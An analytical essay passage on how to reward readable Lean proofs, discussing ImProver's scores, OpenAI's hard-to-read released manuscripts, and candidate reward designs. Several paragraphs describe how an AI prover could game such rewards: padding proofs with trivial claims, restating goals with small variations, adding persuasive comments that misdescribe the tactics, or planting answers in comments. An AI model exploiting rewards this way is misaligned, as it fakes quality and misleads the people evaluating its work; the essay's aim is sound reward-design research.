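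Brevity and readability conflict in the example that Ahuja and colleagues use to introduce ImProver, a lemma from a human-written solution to Problem 2 of the 2022 olympiad. Every number has exactly one partner, partnership is mutual, and the lemma states that the partner of $x$'s partner is $x$. The original proof takes $y$ to be the partner of $x$ and $w$ to be the partner of $y$, then proves `x = w` as a separate claim. The shortened version does the same reasoning inside the brackets of a `rw`, without stating that $x$ and $w$ are equal. The table gives scores for both versions, and for the short version with two irrelevant claims added, such as `have : 1 = 1 := rfl`.

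| Version | Tactics | Stated claims | Declarative score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 2 | 17% | −2 |
| Optimized for length | 6 | 0 | 0% | −6 |
| Optimized for length, with two irrelevant claims | 8 | 2 | 25% | +2 |

ImProver halved the proof without heavy automation, and the declarative score still fell to zero. Whether the shorter proof is harder to read depends on the reader. A newcomer would probably want to see `x = w` written out, while an experienced Lean user may prefer the six-line version. An editor that displays the goal after each tactic supplies some of the missing information.

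Neither structural score would be safe as a training reward. In the last row, adding two worthless lines to the short proof gives it a better score than the original. Ahuja and colleagues also warn about unused `have` steps, and they guided ImProver with human-written examples instead of training it to maximize a score.

### Hundreds of proofs without readers

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company promised more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Even when Lean has verified a result, mathematicians still have to read the argument to understand it or use its methods.

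OpenAI's manuscripts have been difficult to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. That is one reader's experience of one paper, but OpenAI seems to accept that there is a problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes its commitment to improve the exposition in future releases. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company relied on people to edit the write-up of its Riemann zeta function result for readability.

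In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make the harshest criticism, calling the release industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and generalizing its proof. They now add that a flood of unexamined manuscripts will exhaust the limited attention this process depends on. Their paper is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how people read the manuscripts.

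Mathematicians have limited attention, so they can read more proofs if each one is shorter. But DeMillo and Lipton complain that the proofs are dense as well as numerous, and removing more steps from a dense proof would make it harder to follow. A penalty that halved the hypothetical 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still leave more than anyone could read. A reader of a proof that size needs a guide to its main ideas and important lemmas, which depends more on how the proof is organized than on how long it is.

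These complaints are mostly about papers in ordinary mathematical prose, not Lean scripts. But the readability of a script matters even when there is a separate explanation for people, because the explanation may describe a different proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem with the accompanying Lean code and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who wants to study the argument Lean checked would then have to get it from the code.

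### What else a reward could measure

Counting named intermediate claims is the easiest alternative to measuring length, but a simple count can go badly wrong, as it does for the long proof of the 1990 Putnam problem. ImProver's declarative score counts the five `have` steps in that proof that explicitly state a claim, even though three of them state the same formula, one applies the formula to a particular $n$, and the last repeats the theorem. The score leaves out the four steps that usefully list the facts behind the general case, because the proof names those facts without writing them out.

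Developers could remove irrelevant claims by deleting each one and checking whether the proof still works. This would catch `1 = 1` but not a restatement of the theorem, which the proof cites at the end, so developers would also have to reject claims that match the current goal. A model could get around this rule with trivial variations, such as $2^n+n!$ in place of $n!+2^n$. Rewarding descriptive names has a similar weakness, because Lean doesn't check that a fact called `remainders_repeat` is about remainders.

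Another possibility is to limit how much work automation may do between one stated claim and the next. In the 2015 problem, a tight limit might force the prover to state the ten-term rule instead of leaving it to `omega`. But the amount of computation in a step is a poor measure of how hard the step is for a person to understand. Expanding a long product can take a lot of computation and still be easy to follow, while a clever substitution can be hard to follow even though it takes almost none. A prover could also meet the limit by cutting a calculation into arbitrary pieces and stating a meaningless claim for each.

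Judges could rate clarity directly, but they may not agree. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess one proof and found widespread disagreement about its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. Averaging many ratings would reduce the noise, but it would also hide real differences between readers, such as how much they already know. The ratings would also have to be independent. Inglis and Aberdein's *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?* reports an experiment in which mathematicians' judgements of the aesthetic qualities of proofs tended to move towards those of others.

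People may also confuse understanding a proof with liking it. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, found a moderate association between undergraduates' self-reported understanding of a proof and their ratings of its aesthetics. The direction of the effect is unclear, but a prover trained on clarity ratings might learn to write proofs that look attractive without being easier to follow.

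Training would need far more ratings than people could supply, so developers would probably use a language model as the judge. The most obvious way for a prover to exploit this judge would be to add comments that fluently explain an argument the tactics don't carry out. Removing comments before judging would prevent this, but it would also discard accurate explanations, which are often what a reader most needs. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that learned judges may be harder to exploit than fixed formulas. That seems plausible for tricks such as `1 = 1`, but less so for persuasive text.

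A test of comprehension would be harder to fake than a rating, and research on software offers a model. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that some of what researchers know about understanding programs will carry over to proofs. For his doctoral work in the 1980s, he analyzed what programmers said aloud during maintenance tasks. A study of formal proofs could likewise give readers either the long or the short version of a proof and set them a task that depends on the idea behind it. After reading a proof of the 2015 problem, for example, they could try to find all the terms that are multiples of 181. Readers of the short version would have to rediscover the ten-term rule that the long version provides.

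To use such a test in training, developers would need a model as the reader, preferably one too weak to prove the theorem alone. They could ask it the same questions with and without the proof and reward the prover for the improvement in its answers. The questions would have to be hidden from the prover, or it could write the answers into the proof's comments. A proof that helps a small language model may not help a person, so developers would also have to check some of the results with human readers.
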